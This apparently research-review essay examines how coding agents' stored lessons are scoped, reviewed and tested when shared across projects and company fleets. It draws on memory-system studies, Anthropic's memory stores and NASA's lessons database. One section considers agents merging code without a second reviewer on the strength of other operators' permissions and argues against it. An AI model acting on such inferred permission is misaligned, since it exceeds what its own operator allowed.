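*MemoSync* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory system that consults the developer who is about to use a lesson in a new project. Before building it, the researchers interviewed 12 developers who use coding agents on several projects. Ten said they usually copied their old notes into a new project with little revision, and the agent often behaved unexpectedly as a result. Nine wanted guidance on which memories could move unchanged, which needed rewriting and which should stay behind.

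MemoSync gives every memory one of three scopes: all of a developer's work, one project, or one session. When the developer starts a task, it handles memories from other projects in three steps:

1. It picks out a memory that may help and reduces it to a principle, leaving out details of the old project.
2. It rewrites the principle for the new project, using that project's memories and the current task.
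3. It shows the developer the original, the principle and the rewritten rule, and proposes a scope. It stores the rule only if the developer approves.

In the researchers' example, the original memory is about recomputing an order's total before starting a payment through the payment service Stripe. The principle is never to trust a total sent by the client, and to recompute it on the server. In the new project, an online shop, this becomes a rule to compute the total from stored prices. The developer accepts the rule for one session and later extends it to the whole project.

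Seeing all three forms makes it easier to notice when a condition has been lost, such as the shared database in the lesson about tests. In a fleet, though, privacy may prevent the receiving company from seeing the original, so someone at the company where the lesson began would have to make this check.

The main trial had 132 participants, 44 for each of three kinds of memory. Everyone worked with the same coding agent on an apartment rental website and a car rental website, with two sessions on each. The first group used MemoSync. In the second group, the agent updated its memory without review, and the system copied that memory into the second project. These participants could read a summary and ask for changes. The third group shared a text file with the agent, much like a repository's instruction file. After each session, participants said how closely each stored entry matched what they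 wanted and what scope they wanted it to have.

MemoSync did better on content than on scope. It scored 88.0% on how well the content matched participants' wishes, compared with 77.6% for automatic memory and 66.2% for the shared file, and its lead over both was statistically significant. On scope, MemoSync scored 75.7% and the shared file 57.8%, but MemoSync's lead over automatic memory was not significant (p = 0.126). In the first session of the second project, just after memories had carried over from the first, MemoSync scored 68.0% and automatic memory 69.7%.

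Zhang and colleagues suggest that the two websites were too alike for scope to matter much. Both were rental sites built with the same tools, so few rules from one would conflict with the other. The trial therefore didn't test the harder case for a fleet, where projects differ so much that most lessons from one shouldn't be applied to another.

MemoSync's participants also built better websites, earning 59.8% of the available points, compared with 47.7% with automatic memory and 51.1% with the shared file. But this lead appeared in the first session, before any memory could have come from another project, so better transfer between projects can't explain all of it.

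The scope scores also suggest that approval is weaker protection than it sounds. MemoSync's participants had to approve every change to the store, yet about a quarter of the stored scopes differed from the ones they said they wanted. Some may have changed their minds, since the researchers think the right scope becomes clearer as people use a memory. Others may have approved an entry for its content and paid little attention to its label. Participants were also wrong about a quarter of the time when asked what scope the system had given each entry.

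These scores measure agreement with the participant. That is a sensible standard for her preferences and her project's conventions, but it would be a poor one for a claim about how tests behave at other companies, because she could be wrong about that.

### What people can review in Anthropic's system

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, runs a hosted service for agents called Managed Agents. Its memory consists of *stores*, collections of text files that agents read and edit as they work. According to *Using agent memory*, a developer can attach up to eight stores to a session and make any of them read-only, so the software rejects an agent's attempts to write to it. *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* gives the example of a read-only store for a whole organization alongside a writable store for each user.

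Stores are writable unless the developer changes the setting. An agent's new lesson goes straight into a writable shared store and reaches other sessions that use the store without anyone's approval, so people can only correct it afterwards. The service logs which agent and session each change came from and keeps old versions for 30 days, or longer for the recent versions of a file still in use. To undo a change, someone has to find the earlier version and write it back. This restores the text but doesn't undo work that agents did while the wrong lesson was there.

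In May 2026, Anthropic added *dreaming*, a process that reorganizes a memory store between sessions. Anthropic's *Dreams* explains that a model reads a store together with the transcripts of up to 100 past sessions, then writes a new store, merging duplicates, replacing outdated or contradicted entries with the latest value, and adding patterns it found. The original store is unchanged, so a person can read the new one, edit it, and use or discard it. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) says that developers can also let dreaming update memory automatically. The patterns it looks for include preferences that a team shares, so dreaming can also make decisions about scope.

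| Change | Can a person review it before it takes effect? |
|---|---|
| An agent edits a writable store | No, but a person can reverse it later |
| An agent tries to edit a read-only store | There is nothing to review, because the software rejects the edit |
| Dreaming, with review | Yes, by reading the new store before agents use it |
| Dreaming, with automatic updates | No |

Replacing a contradicted entry with the latest value makes sense when a user has changed her mind. But if the transcripts come from two teams with different naming schemes, the latest value may be the other team's convention. The new store could then contain one rule and no sign of the disagreement, so a reviewer would need to compare it with the original store.

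A developer who wants a person to approve every promotion can let agents write only to their own deployment's store, make the shared store read-only for them, and have a reviewer copy lessons across. Mubit uses an automatic gate instead of a reviewer.

### Why ten permissions don't make an eleventh

Suppose ten operators have told their agents to merge without a second reviewer, the merges have gone well, and an eleventh company joins the fleet. By Laplace's rule of succession, the chance that its operator would also allow this is 11/12, or about 92%. Even if that's accurate, the eleventh operator hasn't agreed to anything. The ten operators could waive review of their own code, but neither they nor the pool's administrator can waive it for the eleventh company.

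The prediction is probably too high, because operators who want a second reviewer may never mention it. Their agents already wait for one, so they write no lesson about it. The ten permissions could come from a fleet of ten companies or 200. In a fleet of 200, only 5% of operators would have given the permission.

The retry lesson is different because ten successful retries help an agent predict how an eleventh service will behave. Before merging, though, the agent needs to know what one particular operator has decided. It can ask the operator or look for a record of the decision.

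The best reply is that agents rely on unspoken permission all the time. No operator lists every file that an agent may open, and an agent that asked before each step would be useless. Some of the nine developers who used MemoSync on their own projects for a week wanted it to stop asking them to confirm simple instructions. On this view, if nearly all operators allow something, agents should treat it as allowed until someone objects.

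Acting without asking is reasonable for some actions. Suppose 95% of operators allow an action and asking takes two minutes. Across 20 companies, acting without asking saves 40 minutes in total and, on average, goes against the operator's wishes at one company. It is worthwhile on average only if the harm at that company is equivalent to less than 40 minutes of lost time. Opening a file that the operator would rather have kept closed will often do less harm than that. An unreviewed merge that breaks a payment system does far more, and even if 99% of operators allowed such merges, the limit would rise only to 200 minutes. The average also doesn't show that one operator bears all of the harm while the other 19 save two minutes each. For a merge, the saving is small in any case, since the operator can answer once for all future merges.

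Defaults are safer when they add a check. If most operators want a second reviewer, the fleet can make waiting for one the default everywhere, because an operator who doesn't want the review loses only some time before changing the setting. Common practice can therefore justify defaults that add caution or allow ordinary steps that are easy to undo. If a default allows anything more serious, the operator should see it before it applies, perhaps as a setting on the page where she connects the agent to her codebase. If the setting is clear and she leaves it on, she has made the decision herself. A lesson in the shared pool doesn't give her that chance, because operators mostly don't read the pool.

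### Lessons that NASA collected by hand

Organizations collected lessons from staff long before they had agents. NASA's Lessons Learned Information System, which started on paper in 1992 and moved online in 1994, is unusually well documented because auditors examined it twice. The NASA Office of Inspector General's *Review of NASA's Lessons Learned Information System* (2012) describes the intended process for adding a lesson. A committee at a NASA centre checked the lesson, consulting an expert if necessary, and wrote a recommendation. A manager at the centre then arranged patent, export-control and other legal clearance, headquarters reviewed the lesson, and a curator added it to the database.

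The General Accounting Office, which investigates government spending for the US Congress, published the first audit, *NASA* (2002). It surveyed NASA's 192 programme and project managers, of whom 115 responded. *NASA managers not sharing lessons learned, report says* (Government Executive, 2002) reports that only 23% had ever entered anything into the system. Managers learned mainly from project reviews and conversations with colleagues. The database held more than 900 lessons, and one manager complained of having to search through irrelevant ones to find "the few 'jewels'". NASA screened lessons for relevance before adding them but never checked them again.

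Ten years later, the Inspector General's auditors surveyed the managers of 28 recent space and science projects. Sixteen had used the system, 12 had contributed to it, and only six called it useful. Several of their reasons for not contributing to the system or using it were judgements about scope. One manager had kept lessons out because they applied only to satellites the project itself developed. Others had ignored the database because its lessons came from projects "vastly different" from their own.

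The auditors didn't test whether these judgements were right. The satellite manager may have been right, since the project applied its lessons to the next satellite in the series. But a manager who knows one project well may see what is unusual about it more easily than what it shares with other projects. If so, asking only the people closest to a lesson will result in too few lessons being promoted.

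General lessons can also go unused after someone has recorded them. One lesson from NASA's failed Mars Observer mission of 1992 was that a spacecraft should transmit data about its condition during critical moments. GAO reports that the designers of the Mars Polar Lander didn't follow this lesson, so the lander couldn't send such data during its descent in December 1999, when NASA lost it. The missing data didn't cause the loss, which investigators attributed to the engines shutting down too early.

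Review by hand is also expensive. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory, the only centre that contributed consistently, added 35 lessons in three years. Headquarters paid it $70,000 for the work, or $2,000 per lesson, and the laboratory added money of its own.

Agents would avoid some of NASA's difficulties, because they can write lessons without taking up a manager's time and can search thousands of them quickly. But an irrelevant lesson may do more harm in a fleet of agents, because an agent might follow it instead of ignoring it, as a NASA manager could.

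### How much a reviewer can check

NASA's centres and headquarters contributed 265 lessons in six years. The agent that Jayaram and colleagues tested produced more than that in training alone. A fleet of agents will therefore need an automatic filter for lessons before people review them.

Suppose agents propose 1,000 lessons, of which 100 are general and 900 are local, and the filter judges 90% of each kind correctly. It passes 90 general lessons and mistakenly passes 90 local ones, so half of the 180 lessons the reviewer receives are local.

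At five minutes per lesson, the filter still cuts the reviewer's work from 83 hours to 15. But for 90% of the passed lessons to be general without any review, the filter would have to be right 98.8% of the time. The problem gets worse if general lessons are rarer. With only 10 general lessons in 1,000, a filter that is right 90% of the time would pass 9 general lessons and 99 local ones.

What reaches the shared pool then depends on the reviewer.

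| Reviewer | General lessons shared | Local lessons shared | Local share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| Approves every general lesson and catches half of the local ones | 90 | 45 | 33% |
| Judges 90% of each kind correctly | 81 | 9 | 10% |

The last row is optimistic because it assumes the reviewer's mistakes are independent of the filter's. Local lessons that get past the filter probably look general, and they may look general to the reviewer too.

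Reviewers may also trust the filter too much. In discussing MemoSync, Zhang and colleagues cite a 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey for the finding that people who rely on automated aids tend to miss problems the aids don't flag. Telling reviewers that the filter is 90% accurate could make this worse, because they might expect 90% of the lessons in front of them to be general when only 50% are. The strength of this effect here is unknown. The MemoSync trial did not plant wrongly scoped proposals to see how many participants would approve them.

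The researchers also warn that people may blame a human operator for the actions of an automated system that the operator barely controlled. A reviewer who approves 180 lessons in an afternoon could easily end up in that position.

Even a reviewer who judges all of those 180 lessons correctly will miss the ten general lessons that the filter rejected. Those ten are mixed in with 810 local lessons, so a reviewer would have to read about 82 rejected lessons to find each one.

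### Asking people what they can answer

Team members each know only one company, so it is hard for them to judge whether a lesson is general. They can much more easily say whether their team chose to do something a certain way or whether the work fails otherwise. If the 180 lessons come evenly from 60 deployments, each team has to answer that question for three lessons. Suppose the teams recognize two-thirds of the 90 local lessons as their own conventions and never mistake a general lesson for one. That removes 60 lessons and leaves the administrator with 120 to read, three-quarters of which are general.

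This question won't identify a lesson that is local for technical reasons. A team whose tests share a database will truthfully answer that the work fails if the tests run in parallel. A lesson like this needs a context tag or results from other deployments.

| Question | Who should answer it | What other deployments' results can add |
|---|---|---|
| Did people choose this practice? | A member of the team where the agent learned it | A hint, if other teams do it differently |
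| Does it work elsewhere? | Usually nobody, unless a mistake would be serious | Most of the answer |
| May the note leave the company? | Someone there who can judge what it reveals | Nothing |
| May agents here do this? | The operator of the deployment that would receive the lesson | A prediction, but no permission |

Human reviewers are most useful for the first, third and fourth questions, where more trials can't replace their judgment. For the second, the need for a reviewer depends on how much harm a mistake could do. A fleet can try the retry lesson at a new company without asking anyone, because a failed attempt usually wastes only a minute. A person should review a lesson about deleting old backups before the fleet tries it at a new company, even if it has worked at 50 others, because one failure could destroy data that nobody can recover.

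## How can one test whether a lesson was given the right scope?

A fleet can test a lesson's scope by comparing runs with and without the lesson in deployments that didn't produce it. Each such experiment tests only one lesson. A developer who has to choose between methods of deciding scope, such as counting confirmations or asking the agent, needs to score each method on deployments whose data the method hasn't used.

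### A trial of one lesson

Suppose agents at company A wrote "run the tests one at a time", and the fleet is considering sending it to other companies. A trial could work like this:

1. The fleet picks companies at random from those where agents run test suites, leaving out company A.
2. Each time an agent is about to run a suite, a random draw decides whether it receives the lesson.
3. The fleet records how the task ended, whether or not the agent followed the lesson.
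4. It calculates the effect at each company and combines the results in a mixed-effects model.

The draw takes place within each company because some companies have harder work than others. Suppose the fleet instead gave the lesson to 20 whole companies and withheld it from 20, and the companies' usual success rates had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. The two groups' averages would differ by more than 4.7 points about a third of the time by chance, however many runs each company contributed. Reliably detecting a 5-point benefit this way would take about 280 companies. When every company supplies runs of both kinds, its usual success rate cancels out of the comparison. The trial also shows which companies benefit, which the fleet needs to know to set the scope.

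Runs with the lesson can affect runs without it, because agents at one company share their surroundings. An agent with the lesson might change the test settings so that the suite always runs in sequence. Later agents without the lesson would benefit too, and the lesson would look less useful than it is. Running the trial in a copy of the codebase, and restoring the copy after each run, prevents this. Copies are also better than live code for testing conventions, since following a naming scheme only half the time would spoil it for the people who use it. The lesson "merge without a second reviewer" is unsuitable for any trial on live code, because the trial would make agents merge without permission.

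### How many runs a trial needs

A standard formula gives the number of runs for each arm of the trial, meaning the runs with the lesson or the runs without it:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)²

Here p₀ is the success rate without the lesson and p₁ is the rate with it. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% in a two-sided test, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. Detecting a rise from 60% to 65% takes 7.85 × 0.4675 / 0.0025, or about 1,470 runs in each arm.

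| Success without the lesson | Success with it | Runs in each arm |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 65% | 1,470 |
| 60% | 70% | 350 |
| 60% | 80% | 80 |
| 60% | 90% | 30 |

Finding out whether the effect differs between deployments takes more runs. Suppose the lesson adds 5 points at one company and nothing at another. The errors in both companies' estimates affect the difference between them. Detecting that difference takes about 11,900 runs in total, four times as many as detecting a 5-point effect at one company.

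Mistakes about conventions can sometimes be detected with far fewer runs. If a company's server rejects badly named branches, following the wrong naming scheme might cut successful uploads from 95% to 5%, and a handful of runs would show it. But a trial that counts successful uploads will find no effect at a company whose server accepts any name.

Small trials can easily mislead. *SWE-Skills-Bench* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 98 public *skills*, packaged instructions that developers install for coding agents. Each skill had ten tasks in one repository, and every task was run once with the skill and once without it, in four combinations of model and surrounding software. The average share of checks passed barely changed, from 76.6% to 76.9%. Four skills helped significantly, two did significant harm, and 92 had no significant effect.

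At the 5% level, 98 tests can produce about five false alarms, so six significant results are weak evidence that any particular skill matters. The evidence is stronger where the researchers could see why a skill changed the score. One skill raised the score by 17.7 points by leading agents to use the expected software library, which half of the runs without the skill never added. Another lowered the score by 17.0 points, partly because agents put files where the skill's template had them instead of where the task specified.

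Han and colleagues also report that 40 of the 98 skills changed from helpful to harmful, or the reverse, when the same model ran in different software. They conclude that a skill's value depends on the setup. But if no skill had any effect, about 49 would have changed direction by chance, so this result doesn't support the conclusion. Because they tested each skill in only one repository, the experiment also can't show whether any skill works in others.

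### Checking that agents see the lesson

A trial can fail because the lesson never reaches the agent. Most systems search a large store and put only a few entries in the prompt, so adding a lesson to the store may change nothing. Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Causal Memory Policy*, write a memory's usefulness as

usefulness = chance that the search retrieves it × effect once retrieved

On two benchmarks of long conversations, researchers could not identify the effects of 54% and 67% of the memories needed to answer the questions, because the search didn't retrieve them. When they changed the memory store at random, the text the model received stayed the same 52.2% of the time. An estimated effect near zero could therefore mean either that a memory was useless or that it was never tested.

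Suppose a lesson adds 20 points when the agent sees it, but the search finds it for only a quarter of the relevant tasks. The measured effect is then 5 points, so the trial needs about 1,470 runs in each arm instead of 80. The fleet should put the lesson directly in the prompt to test whether it is right for a deployment, but leave the search as it is to test whether the whole memory system helps.

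Behnam and Wang reserve some places in the prompt for randomly chosen memories. With two places, 90 runs and 32 memories, independent draws would leave about a third of the memories with fewer than five appearances. Their balanced schedule gives each memory five or six. This raised the score for separating needed and unneeded memories from 0.54 to 0.66, which is still poor on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Estimates for a single question reached 0.78, but averaging them over past questions didn't predict which memories would help with new questions.

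Adding text can also change how an agent works, regardless of the text's content. *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026) separates this effect from that of the content by swapping an agent's saved notes partway through a long task. Blank notes lowered average success by 14.1 points, and notes of the same length from a different task lowered it by 11.5. The agent therefore needed the right content, and irrelevant notes helped little. A trial of a lesson could similarly give a third group of runs an irrelevant lesson of the same length.

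### Cheaper trials

A fleet with thousands of lessons can't use 2,940 runs to test each one. It can instead test lessons in batches, shift runs towards lessons that seem to work, or release a lesson in stages. Each of these methods saves runs or limits harm, but loses some information.

Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Memory from Unstable Growth*, sort an agent's lessons into eight blocks by topic and give each block a 50% chance of being included in each practice task. About half of the runs include any given block and the rest don't, so the same runs test all eight blocks at once. Detecting a 5-point effect this way takes about 2,940 runs in total, compared with 23,500 for eight separate trials.

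The researchers then keep the blocks that raised success and test them on fresh practice tasks against the full set of lessons and against no lessons. Across two memory systems, three models and three benchmarks, average success was 66.9% with this method, 55.5% with all the lessons, 54.1% with none and 53.8% when the agent chose which to keep. One harmful block was a rule to always give an answer when finishing a task. The agent had marked it as helpful 123 times and never as harmful. But for many tasks the correct response was to give no answer, and the agent wrongly gave one in 69.0% of these with rules like this in the prompt, compared with 37.5% without them.

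A block's average can hide differences in scope between its lessons. Suppose one lesson adds 6 points everywhere, and another adds 4 points in half of the deployments and subtracts 4 in the rest. Together they add 10 points in the first half and 2 in the second. The block looks helpful everywhere, so the fleet would share both lessons with every deployment. Pham and colleagues also practised and tested on the same benchmarks, so their results don't show how far any block's benefit extends.

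*Adaptive allocation* starts by giving the lesson to half the runs, then increases that share if the lesson appears to help. If a lesson raises the success rate by 5 percentage points, giving it to 1,800 of 2,000 runs instead of 1,000 produces about 40 more successes. But this leaves only 200 runs without the lesson for comparison, and the standard error of the estimated effect rises from 2.2 to 3.6 percentage points.

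Changes over time can also distort an adaptive trial. Suppose a lesson has no effect, but a model update halfway through raises success from 60% to 70%. If half of the first 1,000 runs had the lesson and 90% of the second 1,000 did, the lesson would appear to add almost 5 points. Comparing runs only within the same period removes this error. The fleet should also adapt separately for each deployment. Lesson B from the earlier example raised success by 8.5 points on average, so a fleet that adapted only to the overall average would keep giving it to the four companies it didn't clearly help.

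In a *staged release*, the fleet sends a lesson to a few deployments and waits before sending it to more. This limits the damage from a bad lesson, but a small first stage can miss a local failure. If a lesson harms one in 20 deployments, a first stage of ten has a 60% chance of including none of them. The fleet should choose the order at random, because companies that volunteer to go first may be unusual. It can then compare deployments that have the lesson with those still waiting, although comparing whole deployments brings back the problem of their different success rates.

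### Holding out whole deployments

Testing a method for deciding scope requires deployments that played no part in the learning. Suppose one method memorizes each company's naming scheme and another stores the advice "copy the scheme of the existing branches". On new tasks from the same companies, the first method gets every name right and the second gets 95% right. At a new company, the first method has no stored scheme to use, while the second still gets 95% right. If the test held out only tasks and not whole companies, the first method would score higher even though the second works better at new companies.

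Companies that share a template should all be on the same side of the split, or the method could succeed by memorizing the template. Developers should also set any thresholds on a separate group of deployments and leave the final test group untouched until the end. The test group needs to be large to show that harm is rare. If a method harms none of ten randomly chosen deployments, it could still harm up to 26% of all deployments, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 5% takes 59 deployments without harm.

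Testing on known deployments is still useful for a different question, which is whether the method preserves the conventions a deployment already has.

### What happens when memories move

The best-documented negative result comes from a coding agent tested on repositories it had already learned from. Lindenbauer, Groh and Schütze (2025), in *From Knowledge to Noise*, gave the agent, CTIM-Rover, two kinds of memory. A general memory held lessons about software engineering, and a separate memory for each repository held details such as its structure, coding conventions and common bugs. The lessons came from 236 successful attempts at past tasks. CTIM-Rover then attempted 45 new tasks from the same repositories. In some versions, it could also see the record of a similar past task.

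| What the agent had | Tasks solved, out of 45 |
|---|---|
| No memory | 19 |
| Both memories and a similar past task | 18 |
| A similar past task only | 18 |
| General memory only | 16 |
| Repository memory only | 14 |
| Both memories | 14 |

No version beat the agent without memory. Even in Django, the repository with the most training examples, the agent solved 11 of 22 tasks without memory and nine with repository memory. But the experiment was too small to prove that memory did harm. If the five tasks lost with repository memory were the only ones whose result changed, chance would produce a result this lopsided about 6% of the time. Any other changes would weaken the evidence.

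Lindenbauer and colleagues examined two failures. In one, a lesson contained the word "clean", and the agent investigated a function called *clean* instead of the faulty one. It solved the task once they removed the lesson. In the other, the agent failed to search for a name in capital letters, but solved the task after they added "GRANDMA LIKES PASTA" to its memory. Each test was a single rerun, and the agent's results can vary between runs, so the tests only suggest a cause.

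The agent received every lesson in its memory at the start of each task, relevant or not. A lesson correctly scoped to Django, for example, can still distract an agent from a particular Django task. In *Decocted Experience Improves Test-Time Inference in LLM Agents*, Shen, Zha and colleagues (2026) gave an agent only the lessons from the most similar past problems, and it did better than without memory on software tasks and online shopping. They also used a different model and agent, so the selection of lessons may not fully explain the difference in results.

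More recently, *XRepoSkill* (Guo, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested lessons in repositories that were not used to learn them. It learns rules by comparing successful and failed attempts at the same task. It turns each rule into a check that a program can run, such as whether the agent ran the failing test before editing a file. For each task, it compares success rates between attempts that pass the check and those that don't. It keeps a rule only if the same behaviour emerges from at least two repositories.

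The researchers learned the rules from Python repositories and tested them on 313 tasks from other repositories, in several languages. The rules raised the average share of tasks solved across three models from 47.8% to 53.8% on one benchmark and from 33.9% to 44.2% on a harder one. Over four repeated runs with one model on the harder benchmark, the average share solved rose from 45.6% to 58.6%.

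These results are good evidence that some lessons transfer to new repositories, but less clear evidence for the two-repository rule. Without the step that compares and merges rules across repositories, the agent solved 58 of 113 tasks instead of 66. Removing that step let in rules from single repositories but also left duplicate rules unmerged, so either change could explain the drop. The agent solved only 55 tasks when it was given every rule instead of choosing the relevant ones. The success comparison is also weakened by the fact that the attempts at each task came from 12 different models, so a rule may look useful because stronger models happen to behave that way.

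*Memory Transfer Learning* describes a test across a wider gap, between kinds of programming task. For each of six coding benchmarks, the agent received memories only from the other five. With short general lessons, GPT-5-mini's overall score rose from 52.3% to 56.0%, which is consistent with solving 275 of 491 tasks instead of 257. Raw records of past work raised the score only to 53.4%. The gains with two other models were 2.6 and 1.8 points, which makes it less likely that GPT-5-mini's gain was a fluke.

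Most of the benefit came from working habits, such as inspecting the code first and checking the result, and only 5.5% came from specific algorithms. Agents did worse on some tasks when they had memory. For example, one agent applied a way of writing files in R to a C++ task.

Lessons from one model also helped another, but less than the model's own lessons did. On three of the benchmarks, GPT-5-mini averaged 51.5% without memory, 54.3% with its own lessons, 52.8% with lessons from Qwen3-Coder and 51.8% with lessons from DeepSeek V3.2. A fleet that changes its model may therefore need to retest lessons that worked with the old one.

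Sharing experience can also save money even when the agent solves no more tasks. *EET* (2026) uses past experience to stop unpromising work early. On 50 tasks from repositories absent from that experience, it cut the total cost from $12.70 to $9.60, and the agent solved seven tasks (14%) both with and without it. Seven successes are too few to rule out a sizeable change in the success rate.

### What a sound benchmark would contain

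All of these tests of transfer measure whether memory helps on average. None of their main results shows how often a method sends a lesson to the wrong place. A benchmark for scope would need:

- **Known scopes.** The designers plant each lesson and record where it holds.
- **Majority and minority conventions.** For example, 70% of companies name branches after tickets and 30% use initials, so a method can't do well everywhere by following the majority.
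- **Conditional lessons.** Some companies' tests share a database, and the condition overlaps with the programming language without matching it, so "Python" is a tempting but wrong tag.
- **Change.** Some companies switch naming schemes or give each test its own database partway through.
- **New deployments.** The final test includes companies that supplied no lessons.

The benchmark should score the two kinds of error separately. Let N be all the deployments in the test, T those where a lesson holds, and D those where the method delivers it:

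over-promotion = |D \ T| / |N \ T|

under-promotion = |T \ D| / |T|

Suppose tests share a database at 12 of 20 new companies. If a method delivers the lesson about tests to 10 of those 12 and to 5 of the other 8, its under-promotion rate is 2/12, or 17%, and its over-promotion rate is 5/8, or 63%. When a company changes this setup, the set of companies that should receive the lesson changes too, so a method that keeps sending an outdated lesson scores worse.

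The benchmark also needs to report harm to the worst-affected deployment, because an average can hide it. If a shared naming rule raises scores by 10 points at 14 companies and lowers them by 20 points at 6, the average still rises by 1 point.

The lowest of many noisy results will look bad even if the method did no harm. If the true effect is zero in all of 20 deployments and each result has a standard error of 4 points, the worst result will be about −7.5 points on average. The designers should therefore rerun the deployments with the worst results on fresh tasks and report the second result for each.

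The table compares existing evaluations with this standard.

| Evaluation | Deployments | Did the researchers know the true scope? | What was new in the test | What they measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 5 users, 7 agents | For planted preferences only | Tasks | Tasks passed, preferences met, preferences given to the wrong user |
| Hu and colleagues | Users on three benchmarks | Metadata or the benchmark supplied broad scopes | Tasks, some on websites new to the user's own memory | Correct steps, task success, coding score |
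| *MemCo*, household test | 4 agents, one for each room type | No | Room layouts | Task success, number of steps |
| Hou | 11 customer-service settings, 12 households | Yes, for the effects of actions | Cases in deployments with their own records | Correct predictions, tasks completed |
| Lindenbauer and colleagues | 7 repositories | No | Tasks | Tasks solved |
| Guo and colleagues | Python repositories for learning, others for testing | No | Whole repositories | Tasks solved, cost |
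| *Memory Transfer Learning* | 6 benchmarks | No | Whole benchmarks | Tasks solved |
| *EET* | 50 tasks from new repositories | No | Whole repositories | Tasks solved, cost |

No evaluation in the table has both known scopes and entirely new deployments. Hou's comes closest on conflicting rules because it scores minority cases separately. Guo and colleagues' evaluation tests transfer to new places better than Hou's does.

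Researchers could combine the two approaches by planting conventions in real repositories and adding hidden checks for them, such as whether a branch has the right name. They would know each convention's true scope and could still hold whole repositories out of the learning data. However, planted conventions may be easier to recognize than real ones, because a designer writes them down clearly and decides in advance which companies differ. Researchers would therefore need to confirm a good score with a trial in real deployments, where some conventions are unwritten habits.
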